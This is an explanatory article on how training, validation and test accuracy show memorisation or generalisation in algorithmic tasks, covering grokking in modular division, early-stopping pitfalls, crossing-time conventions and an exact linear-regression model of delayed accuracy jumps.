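# Training and validation accuracy as evidence of memorisation or generalisation in algorithmic tasks

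## What training, validation and test accuracy measure on a task with an exact rule

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to bring the network's answers to a set of examples closer to the right ones. Training accuracy is the share of those examples that the network answers correctly, and validation accuracy is the same share for examples that researchers keep out of training. Researchers record both scores during training and usually compare them to judge whether the network has only stored its training examples (memorisation) or has learned something that also works on new ones (generalisation).

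Training and validation accuracy are easiest to compare on an algorithmic task, where a known, exact rule determines every correct answer. Addition has such a rule, but nobody can write one down for deciding whether a photograph shows a cat. With a known rule, researchers can list all the correct answers in advance, choose which ones to use for training, and test the network on the rest.

### A complete table, cut in two

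The standard example is addition modulo p, which adds two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by p. For example, 3 + 4 gives 2 modulo 5. The whole task fits in a table with p rows and p columns. The table below shows all the answers for p = 5, with 15 used for training and the 10 held-out answers in parentheses.

| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
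| **0** | 0 | (1) | 2 | 3 | (4) |
| **1** | (1) | 2 | 3 | (4) | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | (4) | 0 | (1) |
| **3** | (3) | 4 | 0 | (1) | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | (0) | (1) | 2 | 3 |

A network that stores the 15 training answers has a training accuracy of 100% but no basis for answering 2 + 4, which is not among the training examples. A network that computes the remainder after dividing the sum by 5 has the same training accuracy and answers 1. Zhao (2026) uses the same example in *From Approximation to Emergence* to show that a perfect fit to the training data is compatible with either method.

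Experiments mostly use larger tables. The table for arithmetic modulo 97 has 9,409 input pairs and 97 possible answers. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses 1,882 pairs for training and holds out the other 7,527. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues train on half the table in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026).

Validation accuracy is measured on held-out examples that are monitored during training and may be used to decide when to stop or which saved copy of the network (a checkpoint) to keep. Test accuracy is measured on held-out examples that played no part in those decisions. The two sets are kept apart because choosing the best of a hundred checkpoints by validation accuracy partly selects for luck. To keep them separate, Prechelt split every dataset into 50% training, 25% validation and 25% test examples in *Early Stopping*, a systematic comparison of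 rules for ending training. Many papers on small algorithmic tasks use a single held-out set and call it either validation or test data. This is a small problem when the set has 7,527 pairs, but a larger one when it has ten.

When the held-out set contains every entry of a finite table that was not used for training, its score is the network's exact accuracy on those entries. A network that scores 100% on both the training and held-out sets is correct on every possible input. For multiplication of numbers of any length, even a huge held-out set is only a sample of the possible inputs, so its score is an estimate.

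A random split also makes the held-out pairs in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same source in the same way as the training pairs. As Zhao points out, if a network fails on them, the reason cannot be that the inputs were of an unfamiliar kind. An out-of-distribution split holds out examples systematically, such as the longer numbers or every pair that contains 96. Such splits need care because many networks for this task represent each number by a learned list of values. If 96 never appears in the training inputs, no training example helps to set its values. A low score on those pairs would then be expected, and would not be evidence about how the network handles the other 96 numbers.

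### The gap, the chance level and the loss

The accuracy gap puts the comparison into one figure:

accuracy gap = training accuracy − validation (or test) accuracy, in percentage points.

On a task modulo 97, a network that has memorised its training pairs and guesses the rest scores 100% on the training examples and about 1% on the held-out examples, a gap of about 99 points. The gap is negative if the network does better on the held-out examples.

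The generalization gap in statistical learning theory differs slightly from the gap between training and held-out accuracy. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines it as the absolute difference between the error rate on the training sample and the probability of an error on a fresh random example, assuming all examples are drawn independently from one distribution. On a finite table, a fresh draw can be a training pair. A model that had only memorised 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs would get about 21% of fresh draws right, so its gap would be 79 points. Papers on algorithmic tasks exclude training pairs by scoring only the held-out ones, which would make the same model's gap 99 points.

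Neither version of the gap measures how well the network performs. A network that gets 5% of the training pairs and 5% of the held-out pairs right has a gap of zero. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point about the theory in general.

A held-out score also needs comparing with chance, the accuracy expected from guessing. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) gives snapshots of two networks that have fitted all their training pairs in modular addition, both with a validation accuracy of 0.1, rounded to one decimal. One network adds modulo 11, where guessing gives 9%, so its score is about chance. The other adds modulo 53, where guessing gives 2%, so its score is several times chance and some of what it learned has already carried over to unseen pairs.

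Scoring on these tasks is normally by exact match. An answer counts if it is precisely right, in every symbol if it has several, and a near miss earns nothing. Yet the network's output is finer than that: it assigns a probability to each of the 97 possible answers, and accuracy depends only on which one is largest. The quantity that training usually reduces is the cross-entropy loss, which uses the probabilities themselves. In the general formula that Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, give, the loss sums over all possible answers, but when each example has one right answer only that term survives:

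loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

where N is the number of examples and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the right answer for example i.

Zhao gives an example of how much loss can fall without any change in accuracy. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example. Accuracy may still be zero, if some wrong answer is slightly more probable each time, but the loss falls from 4.6, roughly the value for blind guessing among 97 answers, to 0.8. Training loss can also fall while training accuracy stays the same. A training pair counts as correct whether the right answer has a probability of 0.6 or 0.99, but the loss on it is 0.51 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. As Tian and colleagues explain, training can therefore go on lowering the loss and changing the weights long after training accuracy has reached 100%.

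### Why training accuracy alone settles nothing

The classic demonstration that networks can memorise on a large scale comes from image recognition. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. A photograph of a frog might now be labelled as a truck, and nothing in the picture could help predict the label. They then trained ordinary networks on the randomly labelled data with the same settings they had used with the correct labels.

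One of these networks was a version of Inception with about 1.65 million weights. With the true labels, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. With random labels, it still reached 100% on the training images but only 9.78% on the test images, about the 10% expected from guessing. The gap between training and test accuracy grew from about 14 points to about 90 with no change in training accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network still fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

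Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling whatever of n examples, if each example consists of d numbers. Networks for modular arithmetic are far above that size. The one in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) adds modulo 31, trains on about 577 pairs, and has roughly 89,000 weights. By the formula, about 1,200 would be enough to store arbitrary answers to all the training pairs. (The theorem is about what such a network can represent. Whether training finds those weights is a separate matter, and the random-label runs are the evidence that it often does.)

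A perfect training score is not evidence for or against a network having the rule. Networks routinely fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data, which Sterkenburg and colleagues describe as a break with the older statistical intuition that a perfect fit signals overfitting. The evidence therefore has to come from the held-out score, which is how the gap between training and held-out accuracy became the usual sign of memorisation.

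The gap between training and test accuracy is a less exact sign of memorisation than the random-label result suggests. Random labels gave the network no pattern to learn, so it must have memorised every training image it classified correctly. With true labels, we cannot tell from the 14-point gap how many training images Inception had memorised. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on data where only some labels were random. The networks fitted every wrong label, and their test error rose steadily towards the level of guessing as the share of random labels grew. In these intermediate cases, the same network memorised the noise and still learned a useful pattern from the other examples.

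### Crossing times and four patterns

The accuracies change during training, and much of the evidence lies in when they change. A crossing time is the first training step at which a curve reaches a stated threshold α:

t_train = the first step at which training accuracy ≥ α,

t_val = the first step at which validation accuracy ≥ α.

Liu and colleagues set the threshold at 90%, give each run 100,000 steps, and sort runs into four patterns.

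| Pattern | Training accuracy passes 90% | Validation accuracy passes 90% | t_val − t_train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

They found all four on a single task, ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, by varying only the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) and the weight decay (a training term that steadily shrinks the weights). The pattern is therefore a property of a training run, not of addition or of a type of network.

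In comprehension, training and validation accuracy rise together, so whatever the network learns applies to unseen pairs almost at once. The curves don't show what the network has learned. They also don't show whether it has memorised some examples as well, because memorising an answer that the network could compute anyway doesn't widen the gap between the two accuracies. This pattern is more likely when data is plentiful. According to *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, networks that train on a larger share of the table generalise without the delay characteristic of grokking.

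Grokking is a rise in validation accuracy that comes long after the network has fitted its training examples. In the modulo-53 run of Liu and colleagues, training accuracy was 100% and validation accuracy about 10% after 1,000 steps, and both were 100% after 20,000. In the first published experiment, on division modulo 97, generalising took about a thousand times as many steps as fitting the training examples. Such a run shows that a network that has fitted its examples without generalising can learn to generalise with more training on the same examples, but it does not show when the useful change took place. While validation accuracy is flat, the network may be making no progress towards generalising, or it may be making progress that exact-match scoring cannot yet detect.

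The label "memorisation" means that a run's validation accuracy had not passed 90% by the end of training. It covers a run that would have passed 90% at step 150,000, after training had ended, and a run that settles at 85%, though the latter has clearly learned a good deal. The size of the validation set also matters. For the addition task, Liu and colleagues trained on 45 sums and validated on ten, so a run had to get all ten right to pass 90%.

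A network can also show this pattern because the training examples do not determine the rule. In the simplified network that Liu and colleagues analyse, each number has a position in space, and the network adds two positions and reads the answer from the result. If 6 + 8 is a training example and the positions are evenly spaced, 5 + 9 gives the same point, so the network answers it correctly without having trained on it. Pairs of training examples with equal sums push the positions into even spacing. For the numbers 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues calculated that the training set typically contains enough such pairs once it covers about 40% of all sums, and the change appeared at the same share in their experiments. Below that share, a poor validation score is due to the training data at least as much as to the network.

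In confusion, the network does not fit even its training examples. Training and validation accuracy may both be low, with almost no gap between them, so a small gap means little unless training accuracy is also known. The curves do not show whether the network was too small, the run too short or the settings bad. Liu and colleagues found this pattern when they trained the part of the network that produces the answer with a high learning rate and heavy weight decay.

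The borders between the patterns are conventions, and other papers set them differently. *Grokking Can Be Steered* counts a run as grokking if test accuracy first exceeds 95% at least 500 epochs (passes through the training set) after training accuracy reaches 100%. *Predator-Prey Model* (2025) uses a threshold of 99% for both training and test accuracy on modular arithmetic, but 85% for test accuracy on images of handwritten digits. Zhao measures the delay as a ratio, t_val / t_train, while Liu and colleagues use the difference, and this choice can change how a run is classified. A run that reaches the training threshold at step 100 and the validation threshold at step 1,050 counts as comprehension by the difference, even though its ratio is 10.5. If the steps are 50,000 and 51,500, the run counts as grokking by the difference, with a ratio of only 1.03.

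A run that crosses an accuracy threshold may not stay above it. *Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026), a comparison of training methods, requires five consecutive evaluations at 99% or more before it counts a crossing. One of its runs, on addition modulo 107, met that condition but later fell below 99%, with scores under the threshold as late as step 4,470. The later drop did not change the run's recorded crossing time.

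### Early stopping and the assumption behind it

Researchers also use validation accuracy to decide when to end a run. Early stopping with patience k ends training after k successive evaluations without a better validation score and keeps the checkpoint with the best score. Lecture notes from Duke University describe it as a standard option in deep-learning software. It saves computer time and protects against overfitting if the validation score is about to get worse.

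The rule rests on the assumption that a validation score that has stopped improving will not later improve enough to matter. Prechelt tested how well this holds in 1,296 training runs on twelve real datasets. The curves were much rougher than textbook drawings. One had 16 local minima in its validation error before severe overfitting began at around epoch 400. But the best of them, at epoch 205, was only 1.1% better than an early one at epoch 45, and Prechelt observed more generally that later minima never differed hugely from the first. Slower stopping rules lowered the error by about 4% on average and took about four times as long.

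Early stopping can end a training run before grokking occurs. In the typical run that Bertolotti and Cazzola show, training accuracy is near perfect within 1,000 epochs, test accuracy stagnates until about epoch 4,000, and the network generalises by epoch 8,000 at the latest. If the monitored score makes no new best on the plateau, a rule that stops training after 500 epochs without improvement ends this run at about epoch 1,500 and returns a network that fails on most unseen pairs. The researcher would conclude that the network had memorised its training data, and nothing in the record would contradict that. Keras, a widely used software library, lets users set a warm-up period during which the stopping rule is inactive, as R Documentation's *callback_early_stopping* explains, but this helps only users who already have some idea of how long generalisation will take.

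### Three claims in one word

Saying that a network "generalises" can mean that it correctly answers held-out examples of the same kind, that it also does so for different kinds of input, or that it uses the intended rule. Validation accuracy on a random split directly supports only the first claim.

A shortcut that is not addition can still get every sum in a test set right. In an invented example, a procedure for adding ten-digit numbers works out each digit of the answer from its own column and the three columns to the right, ignoring any carry from further away. It is right about 997 times in 1,000 on random numbers, because long chains of carries are rare, so a random test set of 200 sums would contain no errors about half the time. The procedure fails on 9,999,999,999 + 1, where the carry has to travel through every column. This also happens with real networks. The Neural GPU, a network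 that learned to multiply binary numbers, had perfect scores on random inputs but made errors on highly regular ones.

A claim about different kinds of input holds only for the kinds researchers have tested. It does not apply to a complete table modulo 97, which already contains every possible input. A perfect held-out score is only partial evidence that a network has learned the rule. It rules out pure storage, because the held-out answers were not in the training data, but it does not identify the procedure the network uses. Zhao describes a procedure that treats each number as an angle on a circle and combines the angles with the trigonometric formulas for sums, which gives the right remainder for every pair without carrying or dividing. To find out whether a particular network uses this procedure, researchers have to examine its weights and activations (the values it computes on the way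 to an answer).

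## Modular division: validation accuracy that rises a thousand times later than training accuracy

In the best-known case of grokking, a small network fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps but took close to 1,000,000 to answer nearly all the unseen ones correctly. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported the run and named the phenomenon. An ordinary early-stopping rule would have stopped training after a few thousand steps.

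### Half a division table

The task was division modulo 97, in which x / y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y, modulo 97. For example, 3 / 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 97. Division by 0 has no answer, so there are 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations. Power and colleagues picked half of them at random for training and held out the other 4,656 for validation. Guessing would get about 48 of those right, or 1%.

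Their network was a transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. It had two layers and about 400,000 weights, excluding those that represent the symbols. The network received each equation as five symbols (x, a sign for the operation, y, an equals sign and the answer), and only the answer counted towards loss and accuracy. Even the numbers were arbitrary symbols. Nothing in the input showed that 50 comes after 49, so the network could learn about a symbol only from the equations that contained it. Power and colleagues liken the task to solving a Sudoku.

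With arbitrary symbols, division is no harder than subtraction. Every number from 1 to 96 is a power of 5 modulo 97, and dividing one power by another means subtracting the exponents. Replacing each number with its exponent therefore turns the division table, apart from the row for 0, into the table for subtraction modulo 96. The two tables are equivalent for a network whose inputs are arbitrary symbols, and in the experiments subtraction and division needed about the same share of the table for training.

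Training accuracy was close to 100% before step 1,000. Validation accuracy showed very little sign of generalisation until step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. At the experiments' usual batch size of 512, a million steps is about 110,000 passes through the 4,656 training equations.

The validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. While validation accuracy stayed near chance, the network assigned less and less probability to the correct answers, which on most tasks would be a textbook sign of overfitting.

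The thousandfold delay is partly due to the training settings. Power and colleagues wanted to show how late generalisation can begin, so they trained this network without weight decay and raised the limit to a million steps. Most of their other runs used weight decay and ended at step 100,000.

Later work on a closely related table confirms that the task alone does not determine the delay. In *Grokfast*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 97. It reached 95% validation accuracy at step 39,890, about 97 times as late as training accuracy. They then changed only the weight updates, adding five times the average of the last 100 gradients to each step's gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights). This strengthens slow, persistent changes relative to quick ones. The network now reached 95% at step 2,940. Adding a little weight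 decay brought this down to about step 790, some 50 times sooner than in the original run.

### Where early stopping would have ended the run

Suppose a researcher evaluates the division run every 500 steps and uses early stopping with patience 5. *Don't stop me now* (2026), a study of stopping rules, defines patience so that only a strict improvement counts and a tie does not. If the best validation accuracy so far comes at step 1,000 and the plateau is flat, the rule works out as follows:

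- step 1,000: best score, about 1%;
- steps 1,500, 2,000, 2,500, 3,000 and 3,500: no improvement;
- step 3,500: training stops, and the researcher keeps the checkpoint from step 1,000.

The researcher reports a training accuracy near 100%, a validation accuracy of about 1% and a gap of about 99 points. These figures correctly describe the checkpoint, which has memorised its training equations, but they are poor evidence of what the network could have learned, because the run has used only 0.35% of the million steps.

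To survive the plateau, the rule has to wait for the first real improvement, at around step 100,000:

(100,000 − 1,000) / 500 = 198 evaluations.

A patience of 198 evaluations is just enough, since the improvement comes at the 198th. Training lasts at least 28 times as long as it does with a patience of 5. Few researchers would think of waiting that long, given how little Prechelt's slower stopping rules gained on ordinary datasets.

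Validation scores fluctuate by chance, and each new best score restarts the patience count. A network that guesses on 4,656 equations gets 48 right on average, give or take about 7, so its score will often vary between 0.9% and 1.2%. But new bests become rarer as the run goes on. If the scores were independent, the tenth would have a one-in-ten chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth a one-in-a-hundred chance. A patience of 5 would then end half of such runs by step 4,500 and 99% by step 10,000. Successive scores from a single network are not independent, so these figures are rough, but a run is unlikely to reach step 100,000 through chance improvements alone.

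Monitoring the validation loss would not help. The loss rises from about step 100, so the first evaluation, at step 500, remains the best for a very long time. A patience of 5 stops the run at step 3,000 and keeps the checkpoint from step 500. Monitoring loss also requires a higher patience than monitoring accuracy, because the loss has to fall from its peak near step 100,000 to below its level at step 500.

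The same rule gives the opposite result on the faster of the multiplication runs. If its best early score came at step 500, four evaluations could pass without improvement, but by the fifth, at step 3,000, the network had passed 95%. A researcher using patience 5 would conclude that one network had memorised its table and the other had learned to generalise, even though the main difference was how quickly they learned to generalise.

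Researchers disagree about how far this problem extends beyond small tables. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) states that grokking on other kinds of data has mostly been produced by starting with much larger weights than usual, and that in large-scale training the test curve usually follows the training curve closely. If so, the division run is a strong reason to distrust early stopping with a short patience on small algorithmic tasks, but a weaker reason elsewhere.

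### Less data, a longer wait

Power and colleagues measured the effect of data on a different table, S5. Its entries are the 120 ways of reordering five objects, and its operation applies one reordering after another, which gives 14,400 equations. When the training set was about 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point (144 equations) increased the median time to reach 99% validation accuracy by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make it take five to eight times as long.

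Within this range of data, a smaller training set delayed generalisation, but validation accuracy still ended at 100%. Training accuracy still reached 99% after 1,000 to 10,000 steps, if anything a little sooner with fewer equations to fit. With more data, the training and validation curves moved closer together. Long delays were typical of training sets close to the smallest from which the network could generalise within its training budget.

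The smallest training set that allows generalisation therefore depends on how long the network is trained. Researchers who shrink the training share of the table but always stop after the same number of steps will find a share below which the network seems unable to generalise, but longer training would lower that share. The smallest size also depends on the operation, as symmetric ones such as x + y tended to need less data than close relatives such as x − y.

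Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured the effect over a wider range. The study covers 384 combinations of settings for a simpler type of network, on division modulo 97 and addition modulo 113. Of the 356 runs that did not break down, 297 passed 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps. For those, Kataria fitted the formula

T ∝ H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64),

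where T is the crossing time for 95% test accuracy, H the width of the network, D the share of the table used for training, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the share of data cuts the time to about a quarter, while doubling the width saves only about a sixth.

When about 30% of the table is used for training, this formula predicts that one percentage point less data adds about 7% to the time to generalise, far less than the 40–50% on S5. The tables and networks differ, but the choice of runs probably also contributes to the gap. Kataria's smallest training share was 30%, so most runs had plenty of data, and the fit leaves out the 59 slowest runs, which had not generalised by the end. A second analysis that included them found the same direction for each effect. The formula is a reasonable average for networks with plenty of data, but it probably underestimates the time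 to generalise when data is scarce, which is when early stopping does the most harm.

More data could mean a larger share of the table or just more examples. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, separated the two for modular addition, always training on half the table. On Schiffman's fitted curve, the delay between 99% training and 99% test accuracy falls from about 4,300 steps for modulus 31 to about 900 for modulus 101. The larger modulus also increases the number of training examples from 480 to 5,100. As a control, Schiffman kept the modulus at 31 and multiplied the examples, either by training one network on several copies of the table with separate symbols or by giving each number two or three interchangeable names. The delay stayed within about a third of its value for a single table, which was two to four times as long as it would have been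 if the number of examples determined it. Schiffman attributes the effect of the modulus to the task itself, since a larger modulus offers more equivalent ways of computing the same sum.

### Larger networks and the delay

In Kataria's formula, width has little effect on the time to generalise, but experiments show that it can determine whether there is a delay at all. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many widths on half of the division table, for ten primes between 97 and 139, with ten runs for each combination. The smallest networks fitted neither half of the table. Medium-sized ones reached high training and validation accuracy together. Larger ones fitted the training half first and generalised afterwards.

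On these tasks, a network could have more than enough capacity to memorise its training answers and still generalise without delay. Song and Ye estimated from experiments with random data that their transformers can store about 0.785 bits per weight. At that rate, about 39,000 weights are enough to store all the training answers for division modulo 97.

The delay depended on whether a network memorised faster than it generalised. For each network size, Song and Ye measured how long a network took to generalise on division and how long a network of the same size took to fit an equivalent set of random answers, which it could only memorise. Larger networks did both faster, but their memorisation time fell more steeply. Memorising became faster than generalising at roughly the size where the delay began, although this crossing point was about 48% larger than that size.

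This fits with Kataria's result. A larger network can generalise in fewer steps and still show a longer delay, because its memorisation speeds up even more. An accuracy gap in the middle of training therefore partly reflects how quickly the network fits its training data, and comparing the gaps of a small and a large network at the same step gives only weak evidence of which will generalise first.

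These delays were also far shorter than the delay in the original division run. Song and Ye count any positive delay as grokking if it appears in all ten runs. In 24 combinations of prime and width that they reran as a check, the shortest delay for each was at most 16 passes through the training set, or about 300 steps. Early stopping that evaluates every 500 steps with patience 5 would not have ended training during such a delay. Song and Ye used weight decay, which Power and colleagues had switched off for their million-step run.

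### Predicting how long to wait

A researcher could set the patience more sensibly with an estimate of the delay. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, offer one. They assume that a network that has memorised its data has larger weights than one that has generalised, and that weight decay shrinks the weights by a fixed fraction per step. The delay is then the time needed to shrink from one size to the other:

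delay ≈ constant × (1 / (η × λ)) × ln(V_mem / V_post),

where V_mem and V_post are the sums of the squared weights at memorisation and after generalisation. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1 and a logarithm of about 2, the delay is on the order of 2,000 steps, or four evaluations in the example above.

The prediction made at the moment of memorisation was off by 34.6% on average over 60 runs. That is accurate enough to choose between a patience of 5 and one of 200, and Truong and colleagues suggest using the prediction as a budget for early stopping. But the evidence for the formula is mixed. Schiffman also found that the delay is almost exactly inversely proportional to weight decay. In Kataria's runs, however, the time to generalise fell more slowly than that as weight decay increased, and the size of the weights at memorisation did not predict that time.

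The formula also gives no finite value when weight decay is zero, so it cannot explain the million-step division run. Kataria conjectures that below a weight decay of about 1, memorisation is stable however long training lasts. Yet the division run generalised without weight decay, long after the 150,000 steps at which Kataria's runs ended. It used a different type of network, so it does not refute the conjecture for Kataria's type, but it does show why a run that has not generalised by step 150,000 may still do so later. Bertolotti and Cazzola report that researchers still disagree on whether grokking needs weight decay.

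### The polynomial that never generalised

All these estimates assume that the network will eventually generalise. Power and colleagues also trained networks on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and these did not generalise within the 100,000 steps allowed, even with 95% of the table for training. They memorised the training equations but learned no pattern that helped with the rest. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on the same polynomial for up to 300,000 steps, and it also failed to generalise.

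A task's rule gives some indication of whether further training will raise validation accuracy, but small changes to the rule can reverse the outcome. In *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer network on half the table for pairs of polynomials that differ by one term. Training accuracy was 100% in every case.

| Rule | Test accuracy modulo 97 | Test accuracy modulo 23 |
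|---|---|---|
| (4x + y²)³ | 100% | 100% |
| (4x + y²)³ + xy | 2.27% | 1.89% |
| (2x + 3y)⁴ | 100% | 100% |
| (2x + 3y)⁴ − x² | 3.93% | 7.17% |
| (5x³ + 2y⁴)² | 100% | 100% |
| (5x³ + 2y⁴)² − y | 72.32% | 2.64% |
| *Guessing* | 1.03% | 4.35% |

Doshi and colleagues propose that networks generalise when the rule has the form h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)), which transforms each input separately, adds the results, and transforms the sum. Division has this form if 0 is excluded, because dividing powers of the same base subtracts their exponents. With the extra terms in the table, the rule no longer has this form. The proposal has not been proved, and the 72.32% result shows that generalisation can be partial.

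The form is not strictly required either. In experiments by Furuta and colleagues, networks generalised on x³ + xy, which does not have this form, once the training set covered 90% of the table. A network that fails to generalise from half the table may need more data rather than more training steps.

A network may still be able to compute a rule that other networks fail to learn. Doshi and colleagues set the weights of a larger, specially built network by hand and got 100% accuracy on whole tables for polynomials that ordinary networks had not learned in training. Furuta and colleagues instead trained one network on x³ + xy² + y and (x + y)³ together, which improved its test accuracy, though it levelled off below 100%.

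At step 50,000, a researcher could have two runs, one on division and one on x³ + xy² + y, both with a training accuracy of 100% and a validation accuracy near chance. The researcher could not tell from these accuracies which run to continue and which to stop. The training loss may give a hint. Bertolotti and Cazzola describe work by Pascal and colleagues, who used rapid oscillations in the loss to predict which networks would eventually generalise. Pascal and colleagues attribute those oscillations to cyclic growth in the weights, but other networks have grokked without that growth, so a smooth loss curve is not a safe reason to stop.

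## Linear regression: a late jump produced by the way accuracy is scored

Linear regression can show a late, steep rise in test accuracy even when the model improves smoothly throughout training. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2024) solved an example exactly in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*. The jump in their model comes from the rule that decides which predictions count as correct.

### A student that copies a teacher

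Each example is a list of d random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A fixed formula, the "teacher", multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The "student" has the same form but its own weights, which start out random. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the training loss, which is the average squared difference between the two outputs over N examples. The test loss is the same average over new random examples.

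If there are at least as many training examples as weights, only the teacher's weights fit every example exactly. The student therefore cannot memorise the examples perfectly without learning the rule, and its training has no separate stages for the two.

Regression has no natural measure of accuracy, because a real-valued prediction almost never matches its target exactly. Levi and colleagues adopted a convention from earlier grokking experiments, counting a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε.

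### How a smooth loss becomes a jump in accuracy

The student's error on a random example follows a normal distribution with mean 0, and the variance of this distribution is the loss L. A prediction is correct if its error lies between −√ε and √ε, so

accuracy = erf(√(ε / 2L)).

The error function is written erf, and erf(k/√2) is the probability that a normal variable lies within k standard deviations of its mean. When L = ε, the limit is one standard deviation from the mean and accuracy is 68%. When L = ε/4, the limit is two standard deviations from the mean and accuracy is 95%. Levi and colleagues use 95% as the crossing point.

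Suppose, as a simplification, that both losses decay exponentially with the same time constant τ (the time a loss takes to fall to about 37% of its value), and that the test loss is always R times the training loss:

L_train = A e^(−t/τ), L_test = R A e^(−t/τ).

Setting each loss equal to ε/4 and solving for t gives the crossing times:

t_train = τ ln(4A/ε), t_test = τ ln(4RA/ε),

t_test − t_train = τ ln R.

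With a ratio of 10,000, test accuracy reaches 95% about 9.2τ after training accuracy does. The threshold cancels out of the delay, although it affects when each crossing happens. Test accuracy develops as follows during the delay:

| Time since training accuracy reached 95% | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500ε | 1.6% |
| 3.2τ | 100ε | 8% |
| 5.5τ | 10ε | 25% |
| 7.8τ | ε | 68% |
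| 9.2τ | ε/4 | 95% |

The test loss falls by the same percentage in every interval of length τ, but test accuracy gains only about 6 points in the first third of the delay and 87 points in the rest. The rise looks even steeper on the logarithmic time axis that papers on grokking usually use, because that axis compresses late steps.

### The exact solution

The exact losses have neither a single time constant nor a fixed ratio. The student's error splits into d independent directions, and each direction has a number ν that measures how much the training inputs vary along it. With a learning rate of η,

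L_train ≈ average of ν e^(−4ηνt),

L_test ≈ average of e^(−4ηνt).

Both losses start at 1. Where the training inputs vary little, an error in the student's weights hardly affects the training loss, so training corrects it slowly. The same error has its full effect on the loss for fresh examples. The test loss therefore falls more slowly than the training loss, and the ratio between them grows.

The final ratio depends on ρ = d/N, the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. If ρ is below 1, the slowest directions eventually dominate, with ν close to (1 − √ρ)². The time constant is then 1/(4η(1 − √ρ)²) and the ratio of the losses is 1/(1 − √ρ)². Putting both into τ ln R gives

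delay ≈ −ln(1 − √ρ) / (2η(1 − √ρ)²),

which is the formula that Levi and colleagues derive for very small ε. A ratio of about 10,000 requires a ρ of about 0.98, for example 980 inputs and 1,000 training examples. With 100 inputs and 1,000 examples, the ratio is only about 2 and the two curves nearly coincide.

In the exact model, the delay depends on the threshold. The formula overestimates the delay at larger thresholds, because the losses reach the threshold before their ratio has finished growing. For ρ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01, the formula gives about 56,000 steps, while the paper's fuller late-time expressions give about 20,000 at a threshold of ε = 0.001.

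If there are fewer examples than inputs, the training data contain no information about some directions. Without weight decay, the test loss levels off at a fraction 1 − 1/ρ of its starting value, and accuracy never completes its rise.

Weight decay stops both losses from reaching zero even when there are enough examples. For ρ = 0.9 and a small weight decay, the final test loss is about 100 times the final training loss. A strict threshold can then give high training accuracy and low test accuracy, which looks like permanent memorisation, while a looser threshold makes the same run look like successful generalisation.

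### What a sharp rise is evidence of

Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump in their model is an artefact of the accuracy measure, because nothing special happens to the student when its loss passes the threshold. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) showed the same effect on a related student-teacher task in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They scored one training run with several thresholds, and only some of the accuracy curves showed a late jump, while the training and test losses fell together throughout.

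Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made a similar argument about language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They attribute apparently sudden gains in ability as models get larger to researchers' choice of metric.

A sharp rise in accuracy is therefore not in itself evidence that a network has changed from storing examples to understanding a rule. The delay in the linear model depends less on how accuracy is scored than the jump does. With 980 inputs and 1,000 examples, the test loss becomes thousands of times larger than the training loss, whatever accuracy threshold researchers choose.

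A delay can also occur without a threshold. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved this in *To Grok Grokking* for linear regression with weight decay and more weights than training examples. Training quickly fits the examples but leaves the random starting weights in place wherever the examples do not constrain them. Only weight decay removes these, so the test loss can stay high for any length of time if weight decay is small enough. Even a delayed fall in test loss therefore does not prove that a model has discovered a new procedure.

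### Measuring sharpness

Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to quantify how sudden a rise is in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*. They fit the same S-shaped function to the training and test accuracy curves:

accuracy(t) = a × erf(s(t − t*)) + b,

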